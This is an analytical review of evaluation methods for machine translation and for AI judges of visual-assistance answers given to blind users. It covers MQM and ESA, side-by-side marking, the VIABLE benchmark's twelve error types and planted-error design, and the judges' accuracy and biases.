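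Error marking may have contributed little to this correction. Freitag and colleagues also asked a separate group of professional translators to give each segment a single score from 0 to 6, without marking errors. Their rankings matched the MQM rankings except that one adjacent pair swapped places in English–German and another pair tied in Chinese–English. The raters' expertise seems to have mattered more than the scoring method.

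Developers could use the error categories, unlike the single scores, to see which faults to work on. Two English–German systems, Tohoku and eTranslation, had similar totals, losing 2.02 and 2.33 points per segment. Tohoku lost fewer points for accuracy (1.40 against 1.78) but slightly more for fluency (0.61 against 0.56).

Most of WMT's recent evaluation doesn't sort errors into categories. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), WMT used full MQM for only two of the 16 language pairs in 2025. For the other 14 it used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, but don't say what kind they are. The annotators then score the segment from 0 to 100 themselves while looking at the highlighted errors.

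ESA is cheaper than MQM because it needs less specialist training, but the quality of the marks varies. Average time per segment ranged from 23 to 101 seconds across languages, and the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. Neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. A translation researcher who re-examined the English–Serbian annotations found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and highlighted some correct passages as errors.

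The same researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which an error taxonomy cannot record. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had more of them than the human translation (5.7% of its words against about 4.2%), even though 9.6% of GemTrans's words were in error.

WMT (2026) planned an ESA-based evaluation for 2026 in which annotators compare translations. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data contain 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems, all with an empty category field. Annotators graded about half of the errors as major. Developers can therefore see where each error is and how serious it is, but they must work out what kind of error it is themselves.

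### The same translators using three methods

Song and colleagues tested error marking and preference on news translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation, using 377 Chinese–English segments and 104 English–German ones. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of systems with similar scores on an automatic metric, because small differences are the hardest to judge.

Eight professional translators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German. Three of them judged each translation, and the same three judged it under every method. In single marking, they applied MQM to one translation at a time. In side-by-side marking, they applied it to two translations on the same screen. In the preference task, they saw two translations and said whether one was better or much better, or whether the two were about the same, without marking any errors.

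One Chinese–English annotator marked far more errors than the others, so Song and colleagues excluded every segment this person had judged, which left 220 segments.

| Measure | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
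| Shared errors marked consistently, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Under every method, the translators' agreement about which translation was better, or whether the two tied, was low. Even at the highest alpha, 0.359, they disagreed 64% as much as they would have by chance. Close pairs make disagreement more likely, so agreement might be higher on systems of clearly different quality. Side-by-side marking improved agreement substantially only in English–German, where preference had an alpha of 0.240, barely above the 0.235 for single marking.

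The difference in consistency is much larger. When two translations contain the same error in the same wording, an annotator who marks it in one should also mark it in the other, because otherwise one system looks worse for an error both made. In single marking of Chinese–English, annotators did this only about a quarter of the time.

Some of the improvement may be due to practice. The single marking dates from 2023 and the other two tasks from 2024. By 2024, the translators were more consistent across Chinese–English translations they had never seen on the same screen (46.9%, up from 26.8%). Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons had sharpened the translators' standards, but another year of experience could have had the same effect. The further rise to 67.5% occurred only when both translations were on the screen, so it is better evidence that the comparison itself improved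 consistency.

Inconsistent marking also helps explain why single marking produced so few ties. Two equally good translations get different scores if an annotator overlooks an error in one of them. But the difference in ties also comes partly from the scoring method, because a tie in MQM requires two sums of weighted errors to be equal, while people in the preference task can choose "about the same".

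### Ranking systems without error labels

All three methods ranked the same system higher in every Chinese–English pair and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the remaining pair, preference reversed the order, but the difference was not statistically significant. The translators could therefore identify the better system without marking errors, in about a third of the time that side-by-side marking took.

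Song and colleagues warn that preference may miss subtle differences because its scale is coarse and ties are common. Their own significance tests give little support to this concern. At the 5% level, preference, the fastest of the three methods, found a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of systems, while single marking and side-by-side marking each found one in six pairs. However, a significant difference is not necessarily a correct one.

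A preference score depends on the opponent. Among the Chinese–English systems, ONLINE-W averaged 0.29 penalty points against a weak opponent and HW-TSC averaged 0.33 against a strong one, which makes ONLINE-W look slightly better. But HW-TSC scored clearly better under both kinds of error marking. The study did not test ranking all ten systems at once. Doing that by preference would require comparisons that link the pairs and a method such as Bradley–Terry scores.

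The methods also agreed much less about individual segments than about systems. Single marking and preference gave the same result on 55% of segment pairs, counting a tie as a result. With the same tie rates, about 40% would match by chance. Side-by-side marking and preference matched on 63%. Averaging over many segments cancels out much of the noise, so a method can rank systems reliably even if its result for a particular segment is doubtful.

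### Accuracy errors that single marking missed

A mistake can be easier to see when another translation gets the same passage right. Song and colleagues found evidence of this in Chinese–English translation, where annotators marked 43% more major accuracy errors in side-by-side marking than in single marking, despite marking fewer errors overall.

| Errors marked, Chinese–English | Single marking | Side-by-side marking |
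|---|---|---|
| Major accuracy | 2,120 | 3,027 |
| Minor accuracy | 1,588 | 1,198 |
| Fluency | 4,664 | 3,470 |
| Style | 3,865 | 1,728 |
| Terminology | 883 | 179 |
| Other | 155 | 177 |
| Total | 13,275 | 9,779 |

These counts don't show how many accuracy errors were newly found, because annotators also changed their labels. Among the errors they marked under both methods, annotators moved 724 into accuracy from other categories, mainly terminology and style, and moved 133 out. The net gain of 591 is larger than the total increase of 517 in accuracy errors. Major accuracy errors rose by 907 but minor ones fell by 390, so stricter severity grades may account for some of the rise in major errors.

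The direct evidence is a review of 50 randomly chosen segments, in which Song and colleagues found that single marking had missed many accuracy errors. They give no exact number, and all the segments came from ONLINE-A, the system with the largest increase in accuracy errors. In English–German, the total number of accuracy errors barely changed, from 3,246 to 3,263.

Side-by-side marking revealed some errors that the same translators had missed before, and annotators were able to compare translations and label errors in one pass. It is uncertain how many more errors the method would find in general, because the study covers only news text in two language pairs, and the gap between 2023 and 2024 could explain some of the changes in labels. Comparing translations also doesn't help annotators notice a mistake that both translations make.

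Nobody planted errors in these texts, so there is no answer key for checking the marks. Comparing annotators with each other gives only a rough idea of how accurate they are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human annotation on WMT's 2023 data and found that the overlap between highlighted errors reached an F1 score of at most 0.51. F1 combines the share of each round's marks that also appear in the other, so identical marks would score 1. The overlap between four language models and the human annotators was lower, at 0.39 to 0.44.

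### Comparing several translations at once

Side-by-side marking took longer than single marking in Song and colleagues' study, but a simpler form of it can save time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators saw between one and four versions of an English–Japanese translation at once, marked errors by severity alone, and gave each version a score from 0 to 100. They took 77.8 seconds per segment with one version on the screen and 53.7 with three, a saving of 31%. The average gap between two people's scores for the same translation also narrowed, from 20 points to 17.

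More than half of the time saved came from marking fewer errors. The average number of errors marked per segment fell from 1.9 to 1.5, while the time per error fell only from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. Zouhar and colleagues argue that single marking leaves some errors undetected, and they expected a mistake in one translation to help annotators find mistakes in the others. The lower count doesn't rule this out, since annotators may have found important errors while ignoring doubtful ones, but it isn't evidence that they found more errors overall.

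A translation also scored about 0.5 points lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. This effect is small compared with most of the differences between systems, and grouping the translations at random spreads it across the systems.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a similar trade-off in model judges. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on marking errors in one translation at a time and in two side by side. Their side-by-side marks were more precise but less complete. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of its marks that matched human ones rose from 49.1% to 53.7%, while the share of human-marked errors it found fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. Its score for ranking translations rose from 68.0 to 73.3. The paper recommends side-by-side marking for ranking a fixed set of systems, and marking one translation at a time for evaluating a single system.

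## Twelve error types for answers given to blind users

The translation studies had no answer key. VIABLE, the May 2026 benchmark of model judges for visual assistance, creates one by planting errors in reference answers. The key works only if each planted error clearly belongs to just one of the taxonomy's twelve types.

Naming errors matters more than usual here because the user often cannot check the answer. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an assistant that describes a crossing as clear, which a blind user cannot immediately confirm before stepping into the road. Blind users have workarounds, but these are not much help in the middle of a road. According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), they use their other senses, retake the photo from another angle or run it through several apps.

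Users' ratings are a poor guide to such errors. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13, although 22.2% of the app's answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. Some errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong medication dosage. Low satisfaction ratings typically came from users who already had some idea of the right answer. The ratings also covered the app's opening photo descriptions, 92% of which contained no invented details, so they don't measure trust in the wrong answers alone.

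### Three sources of video

VIABLE uses 10,595 video clips, each with a question and a reference answer.

| Source | Clips | Content | Who filmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking Awareness Dataset | 2,014 | Walking outdoors | Mostly YouTube creators |
| VisAssist | 5,376 | Everyday objects, text and scenes | Visually impaired volunteers |
| VIA-EgoDex | 3,205 | Hands moving objects on a table | People wearing a headset |

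Only *VisAssist* shows what blind users film. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to record up to 15 seconds of video while speaking a question. The footage may be blurred or miss its target. Zhao and colleagues describe this source as indoor, but Gao's team required outdoor scenes too. The answer is visible in about 90% of the videos. When it isn't, the annotators advise the user how to film again, for example by moving the camera to the left. The models that Gao's team tested had trouble distinguishing missing information from information the camera had captured badly.

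The walking clips come from *WalkVLM* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its annotators recorded about 20% of the dataset and took the rest from YouTube. To find out what a walker needs to hear, the researchers had one person guide a blindfolded partner by voice. From these trials they derived six kinds of reminder, including obstacles, junctions and approaching people. They later surveyed 34 visually impaired people, 88% of whom viewed the annotation types positively.

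The hand-object clips come from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset collected for training robots. It contains 829 hours of video from Apple Vision Pro headsets, covering 194 tabletop tasks. Zhao and colleagues used a vision-language model to turn the movements of hands and objects into questions and answers for a blind user. One answer describes how the left hand steadies a takeaway cup while the right twists off its lid. Because a model also wrote these reference answers, any mistake in one would carry over into every version made from it and would be missing from the answer key.

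### The twelve types

Zhao and colleagues based their error types on earlier studies of assistance for blind users and on common faults of vision-language models. The codes begin with P for perception, C for cognition (their term for reasoning), A for action and I for interaction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Code and type | Definition | Example | Evidence a judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
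| P1 Entity or attribute error | Wrong object, quantity or state | Says the hob is off when it is on | The image |
| P2 Spatial mapping error | Wrong position, direction or spatial relationship | Puts a bollard on the left when it is on the right | The image |
| P3 Text or detail error | Misreads text or overlooks a small but critical cue | Reads "100 mg" as "200 mg" | The image, in close detail |
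| P4 Evidence omission | Leaves out critical visible information or doesn't flag visual uncertainty | Describes a platform but not the gap before the train | The image and the user's situation |
| C1 Temporal or step error | Omits a step or puts steps in the wrong order | Says to start the microwave and then put the food in | The order of events, or knowledge of the task |
| C2 Unjustified inference | States as fact something the evidence doesn't establish | Says a shop is open because its lights are on | The image |
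| C3 Internal contradiction | Makes two statements that conflict | Says the only door is shut, then that it is open | The answer's internal logic |
| A1 Safety violation | Gives risky advice or omits a necessary warning | Says "Cross now" as a car approaches | The image and the user's situation |
| A2 Non-actionable guidance | Is too vague to act on | Says "The exit is over there" | The answer and the user's situation |
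| A3 Proactive clarification failure | Doesn't ask for clarification or a better picture when the scene is ambiguous | Names a medicine from an unreadable label | The image, its quality and the question |
| I1 Redundant output | Includes irrelevant or repetitive content | Describes the décor before reading out a bus number | The text alone |
| I2 Truncated output | Stops before giving the essential information | Ends with "The platform number is" | The text alone |

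The four groups don't sort errors by the evidence a judge needs to detect them. In the reasoning group, a judge can find a contradiction by reading the answer but needs the image to identify an unjustified inference. The two interaction types, truncation and redundancy, need the most similar evidence, and Zhao and colleagues check both from the text alone in a system they built to improve judges. That works for truncation, but redundancy may also depend on the scene. A description of a shopfront is redundant if the user wants to avoid a puddle, but useful if the shop marks the turning they need. Yuan and colleagues include landmarks among their six kinds of reminder.

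### One sentence with several labels

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to keep walking, and the assistant replies "The path is clear" although a kerb is visible two metres ahead. The reply counts as an omission (P4) because it leaves out something critical in the image, an unjustified inference (C2) because the image does not support the conclusion, and a safety violation (A1) because the user needed a warning. A strict rater could add an entity error (P1), since the reply in effect denies that the kerb exists.

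All of these labels are accurate, because they describe different aspects of one fault. P4 refers to what is missing, C2 to the link between evidence and claim, and A1 to the danger. Whether A1 applies depends on the user's situation, since the same omission would be harmless to someone sitting on a bench. Participants in *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a field study of low-vision people, also judged errors by their consequences, tolerating recognition errors that hid no hazard and worrying about those that did. A1 therefore partly measures severity, which the translation taxonomy MQM records separately from the category.

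Some of the error types overlap by definition. Overlooking a small but critical cue is P3, but it also omits critical information, which is P4. A missing step is C1 and may also be P4. The full definition of P4 includes not flagging visual uncertainty, which is close to A3.

The shorter definitions that Zhao and colleagues gave the judges remove one overlap but make another more pronounced. P4 no longer mentions uncertainty. But A3 is now defined as giving a definitive answer when the image is blurry or ambiguous, and C2 as stating as fact a conclusion that goes beyond the visible evidence. Both definitions fit an assistant that looks at an unreadable label and says "This is paracetamol".

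Failure to ask for clarification also fits awkwardly in the action group. It partly belongs there, because the assistant should ask for another picture before it gives advice. But asking is also part of a conversation, and the ambiguity may lie in the user's words. In *Not Seeing the Whole Picture* (2026), visually impaired people used an AI assistant while building their own assistive devices. One participant wanted to swap one kind of feedback for another. The assistant took this as a request to remove a module and explained how to unplug it, and the conversation stalled. A clarifying question could have prevented this. The judges' definition of A3 doesn't cover this case, because it mentions only unclear images.

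The list has gaps as well as overlaps, with no type for misunderstanding a clear question, revealing private information or asking needless questions. Hu, Yan and colleagues treat privacy as a central risk in assistance, and they count unnecessary requests for clarification in low-risk tasks as a failure. Their list has only four patterns: silent failures, overconfident hallucinations, badly judged autonomy and information overload. They don't try to keep these fully separate, and write that the four "reinforce one another".

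An evaluator can avoid choosing between overlapping labels by scoring each stage of a decision separately. *PCA-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models a pass or fail for each of perception, reasoning and action, judged against human annotators' notes. In one driving example, the model had to mention that the road was clear, connect this with continuing to drive, and choose that action. When GPT-4 did the scoring, its agreement with human scorers (kappa) was 0.71 for perception, 0.82 for reasoning and 0.94 for action.

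Under that scheme, an assistant that says "The path is clear, walk on" when there is a kerb fails on both perception and action, so raters don't have to choose between the two. The reasoning score is still debatable, because walking on would be sensible if the path were clear.

### What the two-code limit does to overlaps

A judge gets credit for a single planted error if either of its two codes matches, so the order of the codes doesn't directly affect the score. But the instruction to put the more severe error first influences which codes the judge includes.

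The second code makes the scoring more forgiving, since a judge can name both the planted type and one that overlaps with it. But at least three codes are defensible for the kerb answer (P4, C2 and A1). If the key lists P4, a judge that names A1 and C2 gets no credit, although both fit. A judge that picks two of the defensible codes at random gets credit two times in three, or half the time if P1 is also defensible.

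The instruction to rank by severity makes these losses systematic. A judge that follows it will probably put A1 first, which leaves only one place for all the other codes. The VIABLE prompt has no tie-break like MQM's fixed order of categories, so two judges that understand the fault equally well can get different scores.

### Planting and checking the errors

Zhao and colleagues planted errors by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a few examples and human-written definitions of the error types. The model rewrote a reference answer to include one or two errors of specified types and left the rest unchanged. In one example, it created an internal contradiction by changing "closes" to "opens again". Adding redundancy lengthened answers by an average of 114 to 138 characters, depending on the source.

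The two errors in a pair come from different groups, such as perception and action. This rule leaves 53 of the 66 possible combinations and avoids pairing P3 with P4, but error types from different groups can still overlap. In one published example, the model removed a seating area from the description (P4) and added a claim that the path was safe (A1). If the seats are in the user's way, both edits amount to the same failure to warn about them. A judge still gets full credit only for naming both codes, and partial credit for naming one.

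The method produced 100,050 answers with one planted error and 122,023 with two. There are about 9.4 single-error answers per clip, so not every type went into every reference answer. Some types suit only certain clips. A3, for example, is a real error only if the footage or the question was already unclear, because editing the text can't make a clear scene ambiguous. VisAssist has some suitable cases, where the model could replace advice to film again with a confident guess. But the answer is missing from only about a tenth of its videos, and unclear footage is probably rarer in the other two sources.

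Two researchers on the project independently checked 200 of the altered answers, spread across the three sources and all twelve types.

| Check | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Contains the intended error | 94.8% |
| Contains an unintended error | 6.8% |
| Preserves the other content | 99.3% |
| Reads coherently | 100% |

The researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.849. If the same rates held for all the answers with one planted error, about 5,200 would lack the error listed in the key and about 6,800 would contain an error that the key omits. Failed planting on that scale can't explain most of the judges' mistakes, since even the best judge missed the planted type nearly half the time.

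The overall figures could still hide a problem with one error type. The audit covered only about 17 answers per type, and the intended error was missing from about ten of the 200 answers. If all ten were supposed to contain A3, more than half of the A3 sample would be faulty, yet the overall figure would still be about 95%.

The audit was also easier than the judges' task, because the researchers checked whether a particular error was present, while a judge has to choose from twelve. "The path is clear" would pass the check as P4, C2 or A1. High agreement therefore shows that the intended label usually fits, but not that it is the only one that fits. The check for unintended errors would reveal overlaps only if the researchers counted a second label for the same fault as a second error. The rate of 6.8% suggests either that they rarely did so or that overlaps were uncommon. A stricter test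 would have people outside the project label the answers without seeing the key.

Zhao and colleagues caution that natural errors may be subtler and more entangled than planted ones. An assistant that fails to detect a kerb may base all its route advice on that mistake, so one perception error leads to a missing warning and a dangerous instruction. A planted error is probably easier to isolate and name because the surrounding text is correct.

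### A similar division for robots

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides robot failures in a similar way. Its framework, MetaFine, tests models that convert camera images and instructions into robot arm movements, and measures their understanding, perception and behaviour. Understanding includes following the user's request, for which VIABLE has no error type. MetaFine has no equivalent of VIABLE's interaction group.

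VIABLE's judges label a finished answer, whereas MetaFine mostly changes one condition and records the effect on the robot's success. The table gives results for π0.5, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Area | Test | Result for π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Change "grasp the cap of the bottle" to "grasp the body of the bottle" in the same scene | It still grasped the cap in 55% of trials and never grasped the body |
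| Perception | Move the camera or change the lighting | Success at grasping the right part fell from 80% to 55% with the largest camera shift and to 15% with the strongest lighting change |
| Behaviour | Score each stage of putting a peg in a hole | It grasped the peg in 39% of trials but never aligned it with the hole |

A similar test of the assistant for blind users would show it the same clip again and ask directly whether there is a kerb. If the assistant then reported one, it more likely left the kerb out of its first answer than failed to detect it.

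MetaFine's three areas overlap too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the perception test measures how a changed view affects the whole task, so it doesn't isolate perception. The 0% for the bottle's body may also reflect missing practice, because the published list of training tasks includes grasping the cap but not the body. The alignment failure was partly visual. When the researchers replaced only π0.5's image processor, π0.5 grasped the peg in 67% of trials and aligned it in 32%.

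A later competition based on MetaFine provides further evidence of overlap. *Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used a separately trained version of π0.5 for each of five tasks. The organizers scored each task by averaging understanding, perception and behaviour, but the winner's understanding and behaviour scores were identical on all five tasks. Both measured task success, or something close to it, so the second score added no information about that entry.

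Zheng and colleagues learned more from the scores for individual instructions. After training that covered both parts of the bottle, their model grasped the cap in 97.7% of their own simulated trials and the body in 90.2%, which supports the view that the earlier 0% was partly due to a lack of practice. In a task of fitting letters into slots, the model scored 95.1 overall but succeeded with the letter "o" only 82.5% of the time. It tended to release the "o" off-centre or before it was fully in place. After the team revised the demonstrations for that letter, success rose to 97.5%.

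## Naming the error and choosing the better answer in assistance for blind users

Zhao and colleagues gave VIABLE's two tasks to seven model judges: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open-weight models. Each judge had to name planted errors and, separately, choose between a reference answer and a flawed version of it.

### Naming planted errors

When there is one planted error, the judge gets credit if either of its two guesses is correct. When there are two planted errors, the study reports how often the judge named both and how often it named at least one.

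Zhao and colleagues give no chance levels, but they follow from these rules. Two random guesses name a single planted error one time in six. For answers with two errors, only one of the 66 possible pairs of types matches both, and 45 contain neither. The three chance levels are therefore

$$\frac{2}{12} = 16.7\%, \qquad \frac{1}{66} = 1.5\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{45}{66} = 31.8\%.$$

| Judge | One error: named it | Two errors: named both | Two errors: named at least one |
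|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 3.4% | 45.7% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1% | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6% | 2.4% | 40.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Two random types | 16.7% | 1.5% | 31.8% |

Kimi-VL-A3B did worse than guessing on all three measures, and the sample of 100,050 single-error answers is too large for bad luck to explain this. The prompt allows a judge to name just one type, or to report no significant fault, and either choice lowers its chance of being right. A judge that named one random type each time would score only 8.3%.

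GPT-5.4 named a given error almost as often when an answer contained two errors as when it contained one. It named 52.6% of single errors. In answers with two errors, it named at least one in 78.9% of cases and both in 20.6%. That amounts to about 99.5 of the 200 errors planted in every 100 answers (78.9 + 20.6), or 49.8%. The same calculation gives 41.9% for Sonnet 4.6, against 45.9% on single errors.

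The other four open models did better than 16.7%, but the score to beat may be higher. VIABLE has 28,845 single-error answers for its 3,205 tabletop clips, exactly nine per clip, and the total for the walking clips is one short of nine per clip. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues planted only nine of the twelve error types in those two sources. If they used the same nine throughout, a judge that always gave the same two of them would score 22.2% without looking at the video. On the walking clips, MiniCPM scored 20.6%, Youtu 22.4% and Qwen, the best of the open models, 25.3%.

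The two leading judges did worst on the footage that blind people had filmed themselves. GPT-5.4 named 49.6% of single errors there, compared with 54.4% on the walking clips and 56.9% on the tabletop clips. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 42.9%, 48.0% and 50.0%.

Every answer in VIABLE's diagnosis task contains a planted error, so the scores don't measure how often a judge finds fault with a good answer. This could be a serious weakness, because a judge that is too ready to see failure would lose no points for it. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of a simulated agent moving through a grid and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 accepted only about 6% of the successful runs, and Sonnet 4.6 accepted 6% or 11%, depending on how the researchers arranged the pictures. However, the published fractions suggest that there were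 only about 18 successful runs, and judging a grid world is quite different from judging advice to a pedestrian.

GPT-5.4's verdicts in the grid world were also perfectly consistent across the two arrangements, because it rejected nearly everything in both. Consistency is no better a guide on VIABLE, where the judge that was best at diagnosing errors gave less repeatable verdicts than the worst. Zhao and colleagues ran 13,500 samples three times each, with some randomness in the judge's output. Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict all three times on 90.3% of them, Kimi on 84.7% and GPT-5.4 on 65.9%.

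### The hardest types to name

Three error types remained difficult for both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6: omission of visible evidence (P4), internal contradiction (C3) and failure to ask for clarification (A3). Zhao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in all three video sources.

Omissions are hard to judge because the judge has to notice what the answer should have said, whereas a false statement can be checked against the image. The two-code limit probably adds to the difficulty, since omissions such as the unmentioned kerb also fit other error types.

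The result for contradictions is more surprising, because a judge can find a contradiction by reading the answer alone. Difficulty perceiving the video is therefore not the only problem. One possible explanation is that a planted contradiction usually also makes one of the two statements false. A judge that compares the altered statement with the video may reasonably report a wrong state (P1) or a wrong step (C1) and get no credit.

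A judge can notice a failure to ask for clarification only if it recognizes that the footage doesn't settle the question. The models that Gao and colleagues tested were bad at recognizing this, and invented dangerous details as a result. A judge with the same weakness would see nothing wrong with a confident answer. Some of the low accuracy may also come from clear clips, where a planted A3 isn't a real error.

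Zhao and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-VL-8B the error types by training it on 10,000 examples. On a held-out fifth of the benchmark, its accuracy on single errors stayed at 24.9% for the walking clips, and rose from 23.7% to 23.9% for the blind users' footage and from 25.9% to 26.6% for the tabletop clips. A further round of training on preferences lowered all three figures slightly. They conclude that a lack of labelled examples is probably not what limits the judge. But the flat scores may only mean that this particular training didn't work, because an answer that breaks off in mid-sentence is recognizable from the text alone, and a model that had learned even that one type should have improved noticeably.

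### Choosing between the reference and a flawed version

For the preference task, Zhao and colleagues paired reference answers with versions containing one planted error. They showed each of the 33,000 pairs in both orders and counted a success only if the judge chose the reference both times. A judge that chose between A and B at random would succeed on 25% of pairs. One that chose at random among A, B and a tie would succeed on 11%, and one that always chose the same position would never succeed.

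These pairs cover errors in perception, reasoning and action. A separate set of 30,197 pairs tests length by comparing the reference with a version padded with redundant text.

| Judge | Chose the reference over the flawed version | Chose the first answer in both orders | Chose the second answer in both orders | Chose the reference over the padded version | Chose the padded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
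| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 10.8% | 2.9% | 68.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 7.2% | 18.1% | 78.8% | 4.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 34.8% | 17.4% | 13.2% | 3.5% | 80.3% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 32.0% | 21.3% | 19.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5% | 2.3% | 50.5% | 13.0% | 30.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7% | 11.1% | 51.6% | 32.5% | 19.2% |

The first three columns leave out some pairs for each judge, including about a fifth of all pairs for GPT-5.4. In those pairs, the judge either preferred the flawed version in both orders or called at least one tie. The published results don't separate these cases, even though a judge that calls a tie has missed the error, while one that prefers the flawed version might mislead a developer.

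Requiring a judge to choose the reference in both orders is stricter than most pairwise tests, which report how often a judge is right on a single showing. The table gives a minimum for that single-showing rate. When a judge sticks to one position, it picks the reference in one of the two orders, so those pairs count half. Calculated this way, GPT-5.4 chose the reference in at least 72% of showings and Sonnet 4.6 in at least 63%. The minimum for the open models is 50 to 54%, hardly better than chance, although ties could include some correct choices.

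The order of the answers affected the judges differently. On about half the pairs, Qwen and Kimi chose the second answer even when the two were swapped. Sonnet 4.6 also leaned towards the second answer, but GPT-5.4 leaned towards the first.

The open models mostly preferred the padded version, and MiniCPM chose it four times out of five. Zhao and colleagues count this as length bias, but redundancy is also one of their twelve error types, so these judges were preferring an answer with a known fault. Sonnet 4.6 chose the concise reference more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it was worse at naming errors. GPT-5.4 chose the padded version even less often than Sonnet 4.6, but it called a tie or changed its choice when the answers were reordered in about 29% of pairs, compared with 17% for Sonnet 4.6. A tie is defensible when the extra words are harmless, but less so when a blind user has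 to listen to all of them.

### Comparing the two tasks

GPT-5.4's 65.4% for choosing looks better than its 52.6% for naming. One way to put the scores on a common footing is to ask how far each judge got from guessing towards a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}.$$

Chance accuracy is 25% for choosing the better answer and 16.7% for naming the error. GPT-5.4 covered 54% of the distance from chance to a perfect score when choosing and 43% when naming. Sonnet 4.6 covered 34% and 35%, so by this measure it was no better at choosing than at naming. But if a guessing judge also calls a tie a third of the time, the figures for choosing rise to 61% for GPT-5.4 and 44% for Sonnet 4.6. Correcting for chance therefore can't settle which task is easier, because the result depends on what counts as a guess. The two tasks also differ in their mix of errors, because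 the pairs leave out truncated answers, which should be among the easier ones to diagnose.

Judges that were better at naming single errors also tended to be better at choosing the reference over the flawed version, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the seven judges. Most of that correlation comes from the two proprietary models, which lead on both tasks. Among the five open models, it is only 0.40. Qwen was the best open model at naming errors but the second worst at choosing, because its tendency to pick the second answer spoiled half its pairs.

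A correlation between judges also doesn't show whether a judge that chooses correctly can name the error. Zhao and colleagues made their pairs from the same flawed answers that they used for diagnosis, so they could have checked this answer by answer, but they report only overall scores. If each model's two scores hold for a common set of answers, GPT-5.4 could have named the error in anywhere from 28% to 80% of the pairs where it chose correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 in anywhere from 0 to 91%.

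A judge might even prefer the reference for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) provide a control for this in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro plant errors in answers about images, and human annotators then separated out the edits that had done no harm, such as paraphrases. Four judges, including GPT-5.4, compared both the harmful and the harmless edits with the original answers.

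With the simplest prompt, the judges chose the original answer over one with a real error in 77 to 87% of cases. They also chose it over a harmlessly edited answer in 82 to 87% of cases, when they should have called a tie. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison as the most reliable method they tested because it lets the fewest real errors through. But in their own control, the judges rejected harmless edits about as often as harmful ones, which weakens that recommendation. Gemini was trying to damage the answers, so some of the supposedly harmless edits may have made them slightly worse. Even so, the judges seem to have been responding partly to signs of editing, or to better wording in the original.

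VIABLE has no such control, so some of GPT-5.4's 65.4% may have the same origin. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the flawed versions, so it may rate its own edits as more natural than another judge would. That could lower its score for choosing the better answer, but nobody has tested this.

Khan and colleagues also used another model to check whether the Gemini judge's written reasons mentioned errors that its verdicts ignored. They found few, especially in pairwise comparison. When the judge failed to prefer the original, it usually had not detected the error. This check covers only errors that the verdicts missed, so it can't show how often a correct choice came with a correct reason.

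### Preferring one's own answer

VIABLE also has each judge compare the reference with its own answer to the same question. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer in both orders in 94.2% of these pairs and the reference in 1.0%. Qwen chose its own in 87.8%, Sonnet 4.6 in 73.3%, and three of the other open models in 67 to 71%. Only Kimi preferred the reference, by 39.0% to 14.8%.

Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of bias, but an answer by GPT-5.4 may be better than the reference. The references are not a gold standard of helpfulness. A model wrote the ones for the tabletop clips, for example, and a longer reply may tell the user more. Nobody knows which answer is better here, unlike in the tests with planted errors, where the reference is better by construction.

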